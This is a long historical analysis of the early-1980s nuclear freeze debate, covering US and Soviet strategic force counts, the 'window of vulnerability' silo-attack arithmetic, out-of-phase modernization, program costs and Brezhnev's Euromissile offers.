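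The reply is much weaker against the timing claim. The committee said that the new American submarines, bombers and missiles "would upset the overall balance," which is close to agreeing with Reagan that the United States was about to gain. Reagan thought the new weapons would restore safety, but Forsberg thought they would make both governments readier to fire first. A voter who shared her fear could accept the whole timing claim and still want a freeze, because it would cancel gains in counterforce.

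Some critics rejected a freeze without believing that the Soviet Union was ahead. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had worked on nuclear policy in Carter's State Department, told Time that the type of weapon mattered more than the number. He worried that a freeze would leave each country with some weapons that made a crisis more dangerous, and forbid it to replace them with safer ones. In this version, a freeze would lock in a danger to both sides, whichever side had more missiles. Hatfield suggested that negotiators could discuss moving Minuteman missiles from their silos to small submarines near the coast, where they would be harder to hit. This partly answered Nye's concern, but it would have been a new deployment, and a strict freeze would have needed an exception to allow it.

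## Was the Soviet Union ahead in 1982?

In a November 1982 address, Reagan said the Soviet Union had a decided advantage "in virtually every measure of military power," including tanks, artillery and ships as well as nuclear weapons. A freeze would have applied only to nuclear forces, and which side led in those depended on the measure. The two sides had similar total numbers of warheads.

Analysts could measure the strategic balance in many ways. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, has more than seventy charts.

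### The forces, measure by measure

The most useful public counts come from three American bodies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) calculated how many weapons each side would have to give up under Reagan's START proposal. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually known as the Scowcroft Commission, listed both sides' forces. Reagan had appointed it to settle the future of the MX missile. Cavaiola and Dombey (1983) counted warheads for the Congressional Budget Office in *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces*.

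Soviet records on Soviet missiles are now available. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, published many of them, including the explosive power and accuracy of each ICBM. Accuracy is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller CEP means greater accuracy.

| Measure, around 1982 | United States | Soviet Union | Leader | Source |
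|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and heavy bombers | about 1,950 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union | President's Commission on Strategic Forces |
| ICBM warheads | 2,152 | 5,500 | Soviet Union | Congressional Research Service |
| SLBM warheads | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 | United States | President's Commission on Strategic Forces |
| All missile warheads | 7,452 | 7,400 | Even | Congressional Research Service |
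| All strategic warheads, with bombers | about 8,800 | nearly 9,000 | Disputed | Cavaiola and Dombey |
| ICBM throw-weight | 1 | about 4 | Soviet Union | President's Commission on Strategic Forces |
| ICBM megatonnage | about 1,400 | about 3,500 | Soviet Union | Soviet total added up from Podvig; American total from published yields |
| CEP of the best ICBMs | about 220 m | 350–400 m | United States | Soviet figure from Podvig; American figure from published estimates |

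Lowenthal and Freedman reached a similar assessment in December 1982. They gave the United States the lead in ICBM accuracy and total warheads, and the Soviet Union the lead in launchers, throw-weight and ICBM megatonnage. Their view on total warheads conflicts with the Congressional Budget Office figures, partly because Cavaiola and Dombey left out American weapons that were unavailable at any given time, such as those on submarines in overhaul. Lowenthal and Freedman were probably right about total warheads, because the two sides were level in missile warheads and the United States had about 330 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 150.

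Reagan's own START proposal was based on the same near-equality. He wanted each side to cut to 5,000 missile warheads, which by the Congressional Research Service's count would have required the Soviet Union to give up 2,400 and the United States 2,452.

Megatonnage, the total explosive power of the warheads, is the least informative row in the table. Thirty Soviet SS-18s, each carrying a single 20-megaton warhead, accounted for about a sixth of all Soviet ICBM megatonnage but could hit only thirty targets. The area a bomb flattens also grows more slowly than its power, so a 20-megaton warhead devastates roughly seven times the area of a one-megaton warhead. Nash noted in *The Chart Page* in 1989 that American megatonnage had fallen partly because the United States chose to move to fewer, safer and more effective weapons.

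Throw-weight is a stronger argument that the Soviet Union was ahead. According to Podvig, Soviet designers had considered an SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads before SALT II prohibited adding warheads to existing missiles. But this advantage was mostly potential, and a comprehensive freeze would have stopped the warhead production and missile tests needed to realize it.

The Soviet lead that mattered was in existing ICBM warheads, of which the Soviet Union had more than five thousand. The question is whether it could use them in any way that the American force could not answer.

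### How the window was supposed to work

Those who believed in the window of vulnerability were describing a chain of events, and they needed every link:

1. The United States has about 1,050 ICBMs in silos, and Soviet planners know where each silo is.
2. The Soviet Union fires two warheads at each silo. That takes about 2,100 warheads, or 210 SS-18s with ten apiece.
3. The attack destroys about 90 percent of the American ICBMs. The Soviet Union still has nearly 1,200 ICBMs and more than 3,000 warheads on them.
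4. The president must attack cities or give in, because none of his remaining weapons is both quick and accurate enough to destroy the remaining Soviet silos.
5. Both governments understand all this beforehand, so the Soviet Union can press harder in a crisis without firing anything.

By the late 1970s, the claim that 210 missiles could do this was common in American strategic debate. The window was expected to open in the early 1980s and close when the MX and other accurate American missiles arrived later in the decade. In September 1981, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* noted that Henry Kissinger had given the idea credence and estimated that the danger would last five to seven years.

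Podvig traces the change in American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy that gave the idea its force. In 1974, when the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles, American agencies estimated their CEP at about 470 meters, which made them too inaccurate to seriously threaten silos. The agencies expected the next generation, in the early 1980s, to reach 280 meters. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts the government had set up to challenge the official estimates, argued that the agencies were too complacent. The agencies then lowered their figure to about 400 meters, which made little difference in itself.

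The larger change came in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took these for an early next generation of missiles and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 meters.

An intelligence estimate dated 23 March 1982 concluded that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles, which made up nearly the whole U.S. ICBM force, and about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Reagan spoke of a window of vulnerability at his news conference eight days later. He overstated Soviet strength in the overall balance, but his intelligence agencies did believe the silos were vulnerable.

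### The first-strike arithmetic

Two quantities decide whether a warhead destroys a silo. One is its lethal radius, the distance within which the blast is strong enough to crush the silo. The other is its CEP. The usual approximation is:

chance of a close enough hit = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the two distances are equal, the chance is one half, by the definition of CEP. A half-megaton warhead, which most of the improved SS-18s carried, has a lethal radius of roughly 325 meters against a silo that can withstand 1,500 pounds of pressure per square inch. This example uses that silo hardness and assumes that 85 percent of the missiles work, as Podvig did in his own model.

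With a CEP of 280 meters, the ratio of the distances is 1.16 and its square is 1.35. A warhead has a 61 percent chance of hitting close enough, or 52 percent after allowing for missiles that fail. The silo therefore has a 48 percent chance of surviving one warhead and, if the two are independent, a 23 percent chance of surviving both. About 230 of 1,000 silos would survive.

| Assumed CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy it | Silos left out of 1,000 |
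|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 66% | 89% | about 110 |
| 280 m | 52% | 77% | about 230 |
| 350 m | 38% | 62% | about 380 |
| 400 m | 31% | 53% | about 470 |

The upper two rows use the American estimates of Soviet accuracy and give results very close to the 75 to 90 percent that the agencies reported in 1982. The lower two use the Soviet figures. An error of 180 meters in the estimate changes the number of surviving silos by a factor of four. At an average of two warheads per silo, 470 silos would still hold nearly a thousand warheads.

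Pentagon analysts knew how easily such results could change. The Santa Fe Corporation study has separate charts showing how a first strike's outcome varies with accuracy, explosive power and silo hardness. Politicians seldom passed on this caution. The calculation also assumes that about 2,100 warheads arrive as planned and that none are lost to "fratricide", the planners' term for the first warhead's explosion at a silo destroying the second. No government had ever fired missiles on that scale, or fired any across the North Pole at the other side's silos.

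### What the calculation left out

Even a perfect strike on the silos would have hit only the 29 percent of American missile warheads that ICBMs carried. Cavaiola and Dombey estimated that if the United States had some warning, about 6,000 of its 8,800 strategic warheads would survive a Soviet first strike in 1983. In a complete surprise, roughly 60 percent as many would survive, because only about a third of the bombers and half of the missile submarines were on alert in peacetime. Cavaiola and Dombey counted all weapons that could be launched, including those on bombers that Soviet air defenses would shoot down, and assumed that the command system would still work and that no submarine at sea would be lost.

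Their figures also weaken the fourth step in the argument, that the president could attack only cities. Of the 6,000 surviving warheads, they counted about 1,400 that could destroy hardened targets. Most of these must have been on bombers, since existing submarine missiles lacked the accuracy and few ICBMs would be left. Bombers would take hours to arrive, and by then the Soviet Union could have launched the missiles still in its silos. A believer in the window could reasonably answer that such a slow counterstrike is a poor one. Still, a president with 1,400 such warheads and several thousand others would have options besides attacking cities or surrendering.

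The President's Commission on Strategic Forces reported on 6 April 1983, a month before the House passed its freeze resolution. It accepted the pessimistic estimate that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force. But it would not assess the silos alone, because attacks on the silos and on the bomber bases would interfere with each other.

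Soviet ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the American silos, while missiles from submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases much sooner. Soviet planners had two ways to combine them, and both failed:

- If they timed all the warheads to land together, they would have to launch the ICBMs first. American commanders would see the launch and send the bombers up before the submarines fired.
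- If they launched everything together, the bomber bases would explode more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBM warheads landed. The president could then fire the ICBMs at a time when nuclear weapons had already gone off on American soil, so he would not be relying on radar warnings alone.

The submarines at sea would survive in either case. The commission concluded that silo vulnerability was not, in the near term, a big enough part of the problem to justify an expensive emergency remedy, and it recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. This should have alarmed anyone who feared a Soviet strike on those silos, since it would let the Soviets target a thousand warheads with about two hundred of their own. Reagan had warned of a window of vulnerability a year earlier, but he endorsed the recommendation on 19 April, according to the Office of the Historian's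 *Editorial Note*.

The commission was not satisfied with the balance, however, because the Soviet Union could promptly destroy hardened military targets and the United States couldn't. It said this imbalance would be "extremely unstable" over the long run, because Soviet leaders might threaten a conventional or limited nuclear attack, believing that the United States had no fitting reply. This version of the blackmail argument doesn't depend on a surprise attack, and it is the best case for the claim that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. A freeze would have kept the MX and Trident II from closing the gap.

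The commission had the political job of finding a way to deploy the MX that Congress would pay for. Stressing the Soviet threat helped justify the missile, and playing down the danger to silos helped justify where it would go. But the commission's argument about timing rests on missile flight times, which anyone could check, while the case for blackmail rests on a guess about how Soviet leaders thought.

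### What the Soviet records showed

American intelligence made the first correction in 1985, when it revised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 meters to about 390, according to a history by John Prados that Podvig cites. That change alone moves the missile from the top of the arithmetic table almost to the bottom.

Podvig's Soviet evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. Flight tests recorded in the papers showed that the improved missiles that had caused alarm in 1977 had a CEP of about 400 meters, and Soviet planners used 350 to 400 meters in their own calculations. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 meters only in 1983 and deployed them in 1988. In Podvig's model, which uses the actual mix of missiles in each year, the Soviet force in 1991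 barely had the capability that American agencies had reported a decade earlier.

In 1982 more than half of the SS-19s were the original model, which was even less accurate, with a CEP of 650 meters. Two warheads from those missiles would have had less than a one-in-four chance of destroying a silo.

Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. The evidence supports him over the American estimates of the time, but he slightly overstates his case. By the arithmetic above, two warheads per silo with a CEP of 350 to 400 meters would destroy somewhat more than half the silos. A third would raise that to between 67 and 76 percent if it survived the earlier explosions, and by 1983 the Soviet Union had enough of the improved warheads to send three to each silo. Podvig also notes that such simple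 models tend to understate what an attacker can do.

Other considerations favor him. The Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometers, but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away, and errors generally grow with distance. Much also depends on one man's papers, although the 1985 American revision agrees with them.

American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet silos were protected. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. Kataev's records show that the strongest could withstand 1,500, and that about 40 percent of the silos in 1979 could withstand 150 or less. By the same formula, a warhead from one of the better Minuteman IIIs would have had about a 39 percent chance of landing close enough to destroy a silo that could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch, and about a 69 percent chance if the silo could withstand only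 1,500.

Both mistakes made the United States look weaker than it was. In 1978 American intelligence estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that only about 300 of 1,400 would have survived in 1979. By that estimate, the Soviet Union would have lost nearly four-fifths of its ICBMs, about the same share that Americans feared losing of their own. The Soviet Union also had far more to lose, because nearly three-quarters of its missile warheads were on ICBMs.

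### How Soviet planners saw the balance

Officials in Washington inferred Soviet intentions largely from the size of the buildup. The Defense Department's 1983 edition of *Soviet Military Power* described "comprehensive warfighting objectives" and pointed out that the Soviet Union kept spare missiles and could reload silos within days. If Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, even a lead that was useless in practice might have made them bolder.

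The contrary evidence comes partly from interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, conducted in the early 1990s under a Pentagon contract. According to extracts in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviet military accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces had a deterrent role, which was to keep American leaders from thinking they could attack without terrible consequences or feeling secure enough to do as they liked in Europe. The interviewees had reasons to present their old plans as defensive, so their word alone would not settle much.

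Podvig checked the claim against records of what the Soviet Union built. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet leaders argued bitterly over whether to keep a force of exposed missiles, useful only for striking first, or pay for one that could survive an attack. Insiders called the quarrel the "small civil war." The leaders chose the force that could survive. The new missiles could launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos, and the government spent heavily on mobile missiles, early-warning radars and radiation-resistant electronics.

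Some of this would also suit a country that planned to fight a long nuclear war. The Soviet Union's decision in 1980 to shelve a warhead that could steer itself to the target is more telling, because a first strike on silos needs that kind of warhead. The Soviet Union had already flight-tested it. Work resumed in 1984, but the warhead never entered service.

Soviet planners also intended to reach 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and stay there, while American agencies forecast in 1981 and 1982 that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 by 1988. Podvig attributes the buildup mainly to the inertia of the defense industry, including the need to satisfy design bureaus and refill silos. He does not claim that Soviet leaders were indifferent to advantage.

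None of this shows what Brezhnev thought he could gain from his missiles. A 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that described the window called it an exclusively Western thesis, with no Soviet authority behind it. Soviet officers, reasoning in a similar way, came to fear American missiles. According to the National Security Archive, their satellite photographs showed American silos with thin covers, grouped close together and near their control centers. The high command concluded that missiles this exposed could not be meant to survive an attack, so the Americans must be planning to fire them first.

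## Why did the date of a freeze matter when each side modernized at a different time?

Two nuclear forces of equal strength can differ greatly in age. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had just replaced its most important missiles, and the United States was about to replace many of its own. In this pattern, called out-of-phase modernization, rivals renew their weapons in different years, so each appears to be ahead in turn. Reagan argued that a freeze at that point would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, whichever side was ahead.

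### The two programs, year by year

| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | Minuteman III ICBM (1970), Poseidon submarine missile (1971) | SS-N-8 submarine missile (1973) |
| 1974–78 | None | SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs (1974–75), SS-N-18 submarine missile (1977) |
| 1979–83 | Trident I submarine missile (1979), first Trident submarine (1982), air-launched cruise missile (1982) | Improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 (1979–80), Typhoon submarine and its missile (1981–83) |
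| 1984–88 | MX ICBM and B-1B bomber (1986) | SS-25 ICBM (1985), SS-N-23 submarine missile (1986), SS-24 ICBM and Blackjack bomber (1987), more accurate SS-18 (1988) |
| 1989–93 | Trident II submarine missile (1990), stealth bomber (1991), small ICBM (1993) | |

Most of the American dates come from Cavaiola and Dombey, who wrote in May 1983, when everything from the MX on was still planned. The Soviet dates are the ones histories usually give, and they can differ by a year depending on whether the historian counts the first missile on duty or the formal acceptance into service.

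Reagan's officials were thinking mainly of the years 1974 to 1978, when the Soviet Union brought in four new strategic missiles and the United States brought in none. But just before that, the United States had finished putting MIRVs on its ICBMs and submarines, years ahead of the Soviet Union. Comparisons of the two sides therefore depend heavily on the starting year. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a Heritage paper, counts nineteen Soviet missiles to three American ones, starting in 1971. It includes an upgraded Minuteman III but leaves out the 1970 original and the Poseidon. It also lists upgrades separately, so the SS-18 appears four times. Starting in 1970 and counting only new designs gives seven Soviet missiles, one of them not yet in service, and four American ones.

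The United States was also partly responsible for its own gap in modernization. The Air Force wrote its requirement for the MX in 1972 and expected the first missiles in 1986. According to Cavaiola and Dombey, officials spent much of the time between looking for somewhere to put it. They examined more than thirty deployment plans. In 1979 Carter chose one that would have spread 200 missiles over a vast area, and Reagan cancelled it in 1981. Reagan's own plan to pack the missiles close together then met opposition in Congress. Had officials found an acceptable site in the mid-1970s, the two countries' ICBM programs would probably have been much closer in time.

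The last rows of the table weaken the timing claim, because the next Soviet missiles didn't come ten years after the American ones. The SS-25 entered service a year before the MX, and the SS-24 a year after it. A freeze in 1983 would have stopped all three.

### Who first made the argument

No one person seems to have originated the argument about timing. In the mid-1970s, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported Pentagon officials' complaints that the Soviet Union was testing four new land-based missiles while the United States had no new ICBM in the works. In the same article Zbigniew Brzezinski, later Carter's national security adviser, called SALT I a "plateauing in weapons development" on the American side. They were arguing for new American weapons, since nobody was yet campaigning for a comprehensive freeze.

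Opponents of the freeze adopted the argument in 1982. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), by the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that when Reagan took office, the United States had an open production line for only one of its three kinds of strategic force, submarines, while the Soviet Union had open lines for all three. Open production lines are a better measure than a list of missiles, because a country with a closed line needs years to catch up after a freeze ends.

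*A Dumb Nuclear Trifecta*, a later opinion piece in Warrior Maven, argues that Moscow proposed a freeze because its forces were already modern and the American ones were aging. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union had another generation of weapons on the way. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained in 1984 that the Soviet Union was flight-testing another new ICBM. A freeze would have stopped that missile, though Moscow may well have accepted this in order to stop the MX and Trident II.

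Freeze supporters disputed the argument, saying that old weapons would last and that it would be better not to build the new American ones.

### A model of two rivals out of phase

The timing claim is partly right, as a simple model shows. Suppose countries A and B each have a force worth 100 points when new. It loses 2 points a year, and the country replaces it after 20 years, when it is worth 60. A renews its force in years 0 and 20, and B in years 10 and 30.

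| Year | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | A by 20 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | A by 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | B by 20 |
| 15 | 70 | 90 | B by 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | A by 20 |

In this example, one country always leads by 20 points, and the lead switches every ten years. The gap averages zero over a full cycle, so neither country has a lasting advantage. But a permanent freeze takes effect on a particular day, and whatever day that is, one country is ahead. If maintenance then holds both forces at their frozen values, a freeze in year 5 leaves A ahead 90 to 70 permanently, while the same treaty signed in year 15 leaves B ahead 90 to 70.

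The gap stays the same throughout the decade, but B loses more from a freeze the later it starts. If a ten-year freeze starts in year 0, B gives up nothing, because it had no new force due until year 10. If the freeze starts in year 5, B spends five years behind that it would have spent in the lead. If it starts just before year 10, B loses all ten years of its lead. So we should expect the loudest objections from a country about to renew its forces, as the Soviet Union was in 1964, with the SS-9 and SS-11 nearly ready, and the United States was in 1982.

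A country in that position also has a reason to prolong the talks until its new weapons arrive. Critics of the freeze quoted by the National Academies expected a comprehensive agreement to take several years to negotiate. A freeze proposed in 1982 and signed in 1986 would have come after the first MX missiles, B-1Bs and SS-25s entered service. This considerably weakens the complaint that a freeze would have come at the worst moment for the United States, but it also means that the freeze would have stopped less than its supporters hoped.

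### Changing the assumptions

In the model, the harshest freeze is one that forbids all replacement. If it starts in year 5, B's force reaches the end of its life in year 10 and A's lasts until year 20. For the ten years in between, A has a force worth between 80 and 60 points and B has nothing, so saying that the freeze locks in B's disadvantage would be an understatement. But nobody proposed such a freeze. Forsberg's allowed like-for-like replacement, and the National Academies report that the 1983 Soviet proposal did too, along with test flights of missiles already deployed.

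With replacement in kind, the result depends on why forces lose value. Some of the loss is wear, which a new copy of the same missile fixes. The rest is obsolescence, which a new copy doesn't fix, because the rival gets better weapons and defenses. Suppose the 40-point loss is half wear and half obsolescence, and a freeze in year 5 stops further obsolescence. By then A has lost 5 points to obsolescence and B has lost 15. Replacement continues to remove wear on the old schedule, so A leads by 20 until year 10, the two are level until year 20, and then A leads by 20 again. A's permanent advantage averages 10 points instead of 20. If the loss were all wear, the average would be zero and a freeze would lock in no advantage.

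An expiry date also limits the disadvantage. As the ten-year example shows, a temporary freeze can leave the waiting country no worse off, but only if that country can finish developing its new weapons during the freeze and deploy them the day it ends. A comprehensive freeze prevents this by banning tests. If B needs five years of testing after the freeze, it stays behind for five years longer than it would if it could test during the freeze, which is a real but limited disadvantage. Forsberg wanted to stop testing and production so that neither side could break out quickly, but the same ban makes a temporary freeze worse for the waiting side. The resolution that the House passed in May 1983 had a kind of expiry date, since the freeze would end if reductions didn't follow within a set period.

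The model also assumes that the two countries take turns leading, but they might not. Suppose each of A's new forces is worth 120 points and each of B's is worth 100. A then leads by 40 for ten years, the two are level for the next ten, and B never leads. The best time for B to accept a freeze is the decade when the two are level. A freeze while A leads is worse for B than continuing the race.

The two sides were even more unequal early in the Cold War. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, the United States was so far ahead that a freeze at any point would have preserved its lead, and American leaders sought arms control agreements partly for that reason.

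This reasoning treats a nuclear force as one thing that a country replaces all at once, but countries replace different parts at different times. In 1982 the United States was renewing its submarines while its ICBMs and bombers still awaited replacement. The points also don't measure whether a 20-point gap matters. If a force worth 70 points can do everything its owner needs, a rival with 90 gains nothing from the extra 20.

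### How fast would frozen forces have aged?

Lowenthal and Freedman thought that aging under a freeze would be a bigger problem for the United States than for the Soviet Union, but they did not estimate how fast American forces would decline.

The Soviet force was a mix of old and new missiles. By Cavaiola and Dombey's figures, 610 of its 1,398 ICBMs in 1983 were SS-11s and SS-13s, which were 1960s designs, as were nearly half of its submarine missiles. But these old ICBMs carried only about a tenth of the ICBM warheads. The rest were on missiles that had entered service since 1974. In the United States, about three-quarters of the ICBM warheads were on the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. So the missiles carrying most of the ICBM warheads were perhaps five to ten years newer on the Soviet side. This was an advantage, but Reagan overstated it when he contrasted modern weapons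 with antiques.

Apart from Soviet bombers, American bombers were the oldest part of either country's main forces. Cavaiola and Dombey calculated that the American fleet's average age in 1990 would be 28 years without the B-1B and 20 years with it. They added that bombers have no fixed retirement age but cost more to keep flying safely as they age.

According to the National Academies, freeze supporters argued that the Air Force could take parts from retired B-52s, reopen production lines when those parts ran out, and keep missiles working by replacing guidance parts and computers. They thought five to ten years would be no real problem and 20 to 30 would be manageable. Later experience supports them on the engineering, since the Minuteman III is still on duty more than fifty years after it entered service, with new motors and new guidance electronics.

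However, that record was built without a freeze. The Air Force has kept test-firing Minuteman missiles, and Forsberg's freeze would have stopped missile tests on both sides. Both governments would slowly have become less sure of their missiles. Supporters saw this as a benefit because it would discourage a first strike. If they were right, the uncertainty that worried Lowenthal and Freedman was a drawback only for someone who wanted the missiles to be able to hit silos.

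Obsolescence is the harder problem. A freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons would have removed most of its causes, but Soviet air defenses could still have improved. Supporters replied that the freeze would allow better jamming and other non-nuclear ways of getting bombers through. Even so, the problem would have grown with each decade. Missiles didn't face this problem, because the 1972 ABM Treaty already limited missile defenses.

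### What a freeze would have cancelled on each side

Reagan and his critics both tended to discuss the American weapons a freeze would stop. Cavaiola and Dombey also projected Soviet forces, assuming no treaty limited them. They expected the Soviet Union to deploy two new solid-fuel ICBMs, one in silos and one mobile, and to keep adding Typhoon submarines.

| | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
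| American strategic warheads, as planned | 8,800 | about 14,000 | about 14,000 |
| Soviet missile warheads, as projected | about 7,500 | about 10,900 | about 15,500 |

The Soviet row multiplies the projected number of each missile by the warheads it carries, and excludes bombers. A 1983 freeze would have cancelled about 5,200 American warheads and 3,400 Soviet ones by 1990. By 1996, the American total would still have been 5,200, but the Soviet total would have risen to about 8,000. Which country loses more depends on the last year counted, much as the model predicts. The timing claim is right about the 1980s but, on this forecast, wrong about the 1990s.

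The forecast was probably too high. According to Podvig, Soviet planners meant to stop at no more than 6,500 ICBM warheads, but the forecast was for more than 10,000 by 1996. If the Soviet Union had stopped at 6,500 and built everything else in the forecast, a freeze would have cancelled about 4,100 Soviet missile warheads by 1996, somewhat fewer than the American total.

Reagan's officials were working from their agencies' forecast of about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988. On that forecast, a freeze would have cancelled roughly as many Soviet warheads as American ones even by the end of the 1980s. It was therefore difficult for an official to argue both that the Soviet buildup was relentless and that a freeze would hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union.

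### Were the cancelled weapons worth having?

The freeze campaign answered the timing claim by arguing that the American weapons a freeze would cancel were built for striking first, so losing them would make both countries safer. Estimates by Cavaiola and Dombey give this some support, because under Reagan's plan counterforce would grow much faster than retaliatory strength in general. The warheads able to survive a Soviet attack after some warning would rise by 65 percent between 1983 and 1990, from 6,000 to 9,900. Among them, the warheads that could destroy hardened targets would rise from 1,400 to 3,900, and then to 6,700 by 1996.

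The MX, the clearest case, was to go into existing silos, where Cavaiola and Dombey expected only 10 percent of the missiles to survive a Soviet strike in 1990 and 5 percent in 1996. If the United States rode out the attack, the MX would supply 3 percent of its surviving hard-target warheads in 1990 and less than 1 percent in 1996. If the president launched the ICBMs before the Soviet warheads landed, the MX would supply between 17 and 35 percent of the surviving warheads that could destroy hard targets quickly in 1996. Nearly all of the MX's military value therefore depended on firing it early. Proponents answered that Soviet planners could never be sure of destroying the missiles, and that deploying them would show determination to keep pace and so help secure an arms agreement.

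Trident II is a more difficult case. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces had been reassured that accurate Soviet missiles took half an hour to arrive, which kept Soviet planners from surprising the silos and the bomber bases together. Soviet leaders would not have the same reassurance if an accurate American missile were on a submarine near their coast. In the spring of 1983, the Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbied for arms control, warned members of the Senate Armed Services Committee about the dangers of deploying Trident II, and believed it was the first to do so. But Soviet forces couldn't find the missile at sea, so an American president would be under no pressure to use it before losing it. Its longer range would also give the submarines more ocean to hide in.

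The campaign's reply is poor for the rest of the American program. Bombers and cruise missiles take hours to arrive, so they are of little use for a surprise attack. The B-1B could leave its base faster than the B-52, which made it a better weapon for retaliation. The planned small ICBM would be mobile and carry one warhead, so an attacker would have to use many warheads to destroy it. A freeze would have cancelled these weapons too, along with the Soviet SS-25, which was also mobile and carried a single warhead. A ban on the MX, Trident II and their Soviet equivalents would have dealt with the danger that Forsberg described and left the safer weapons alone. She rejected partial bans because money and engineers would move to whatever remained legal, but some of that movement would have been welcome here.

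In a related argument about accidents, the Heritage Foundation said that newer weapons had better locks against unauthorized launch and generally smaller warheads than the weapons they replaced. Forsberg's freeze would have let each side repair its older weapons but not redesign them.

### What a freeze would have saved

A freeze would have affected programs worth at least $14.47 billion, about 63 percent of Reagan's strategic request for fiscal 1983. Some supporters wanted to put the money toward the federal deficit. Lowenthal and Freedman compared it with the administration's deficit forecast of $101.9 billion and the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of $182 billion, and called the saving for that year significant but quite limited. It equals 14 percent of the first forecast and 8 percent of the second. These percentages overstate the effect on the 1983 deficit, because the Pentagon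 would have spent the money authorized that year over several years. The savings would have grown with time, because Reagan's whole strategic program was to cost $180.2 billion between 1982 and 1987, though a freeze would not have affected all of it.

Cavaiola and Dombey estimated how much cancelling the two most disputed weapons would save from 1984 to 1988. Cancelling the MX would save $17.9 billion, and cancelling the B-1B would save $12.8 billion after paying for B-52 improvements and more cruise missiles. A freeze would have ruled out the extra cruise missiles, so it would have saved somewhat more. The two savings add up to about an eighth of the $250 billion that they expected strategic forces to cost over those five years. Much of the rest would have paid for running existing forces, which a freeze would have kept.

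The date of a freeze also mattered to the budget. By the end of fiscal 1983 Congress would have appropriated about a quarter of the B-1B's total cost, and the Air Force estimated that stopping the program then would require about $2.8 billion to end the contracts.

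## What did Brezhnev and Andropov offer to freeze, and why did NATO refuse?

Between 1979 and 1983 Soviet leaders made several freeze offers of their own, mostly covering medium-range missiles in Europe. The argument that a freeze would lock in a disadvantage was strongest there, because the Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile since 1976 and NATO would have nothing comparable until late 1983. The United States and its allies rejected every offer.

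### The missiles in dispute

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020), the Soviet SS-20 missile could hit any point in Western Europe from Soviet territory, and its range of 5,000 kilometers fell just short of the 5,500 at which the SALT limits would have applied. It carried three independently targeted warheads, and its crews moved it on a large vehicle and brought spare missiles. It was replacing the SS-4 and SS-5, which were inaccurate, slow to launch and carried one warhead each.

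In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 single-warhead missiles and agreed that the United States would meanwhile try to negotiate limits on such weapons with Moscow. All 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles would go to West Germany. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low and slowly like small pilotless aircraft, for bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

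West European governments doubted that an American president would use missiles in North Dakota to defend Hamburg if it meant losing Chicago. American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet soil were supposed to make the American promise to defend them more believable. Sloan (1981), in *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a brief for Congress that he updated until January 1983, called it misleading to explain the new missiles as a response to the SS-20, which he thought they answered mainly in a symbolic, political sense. If he was right, NATO wanted some American missiles in Europe however many SS-20s there were, and a freeze before the first deployment would have prevented that even if the two sides had been equal.

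Reagan's proposal, the zero option, did not fit this reasoning well. On 18 November 1981 he offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5, in Asia as well as Europe. This would have removed the threat from these Soviet missiles, but also the American missiles meant to tie the United States to Europe's defense. Sloan reported that most observers thought Moscow would never accept it, but Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted much the same terms in the INF Treaty of 1987.

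### Brezhnev's offers before the moratorium

Brezhnev made his first offer in East Berlin on 6 October 1979, two months before the NATO decision. He said the Soviet Union would reduce its medium-range weapons in the western part of the country if NATO put no additional ones in Western Europe. Later accounts of the offer differ. Sloan calls it a limit on SS-20s, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says Brezhnev would have stopped at 120. Rothenberg's 1982 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear*, describes it as an offer to withdraw the missiles.

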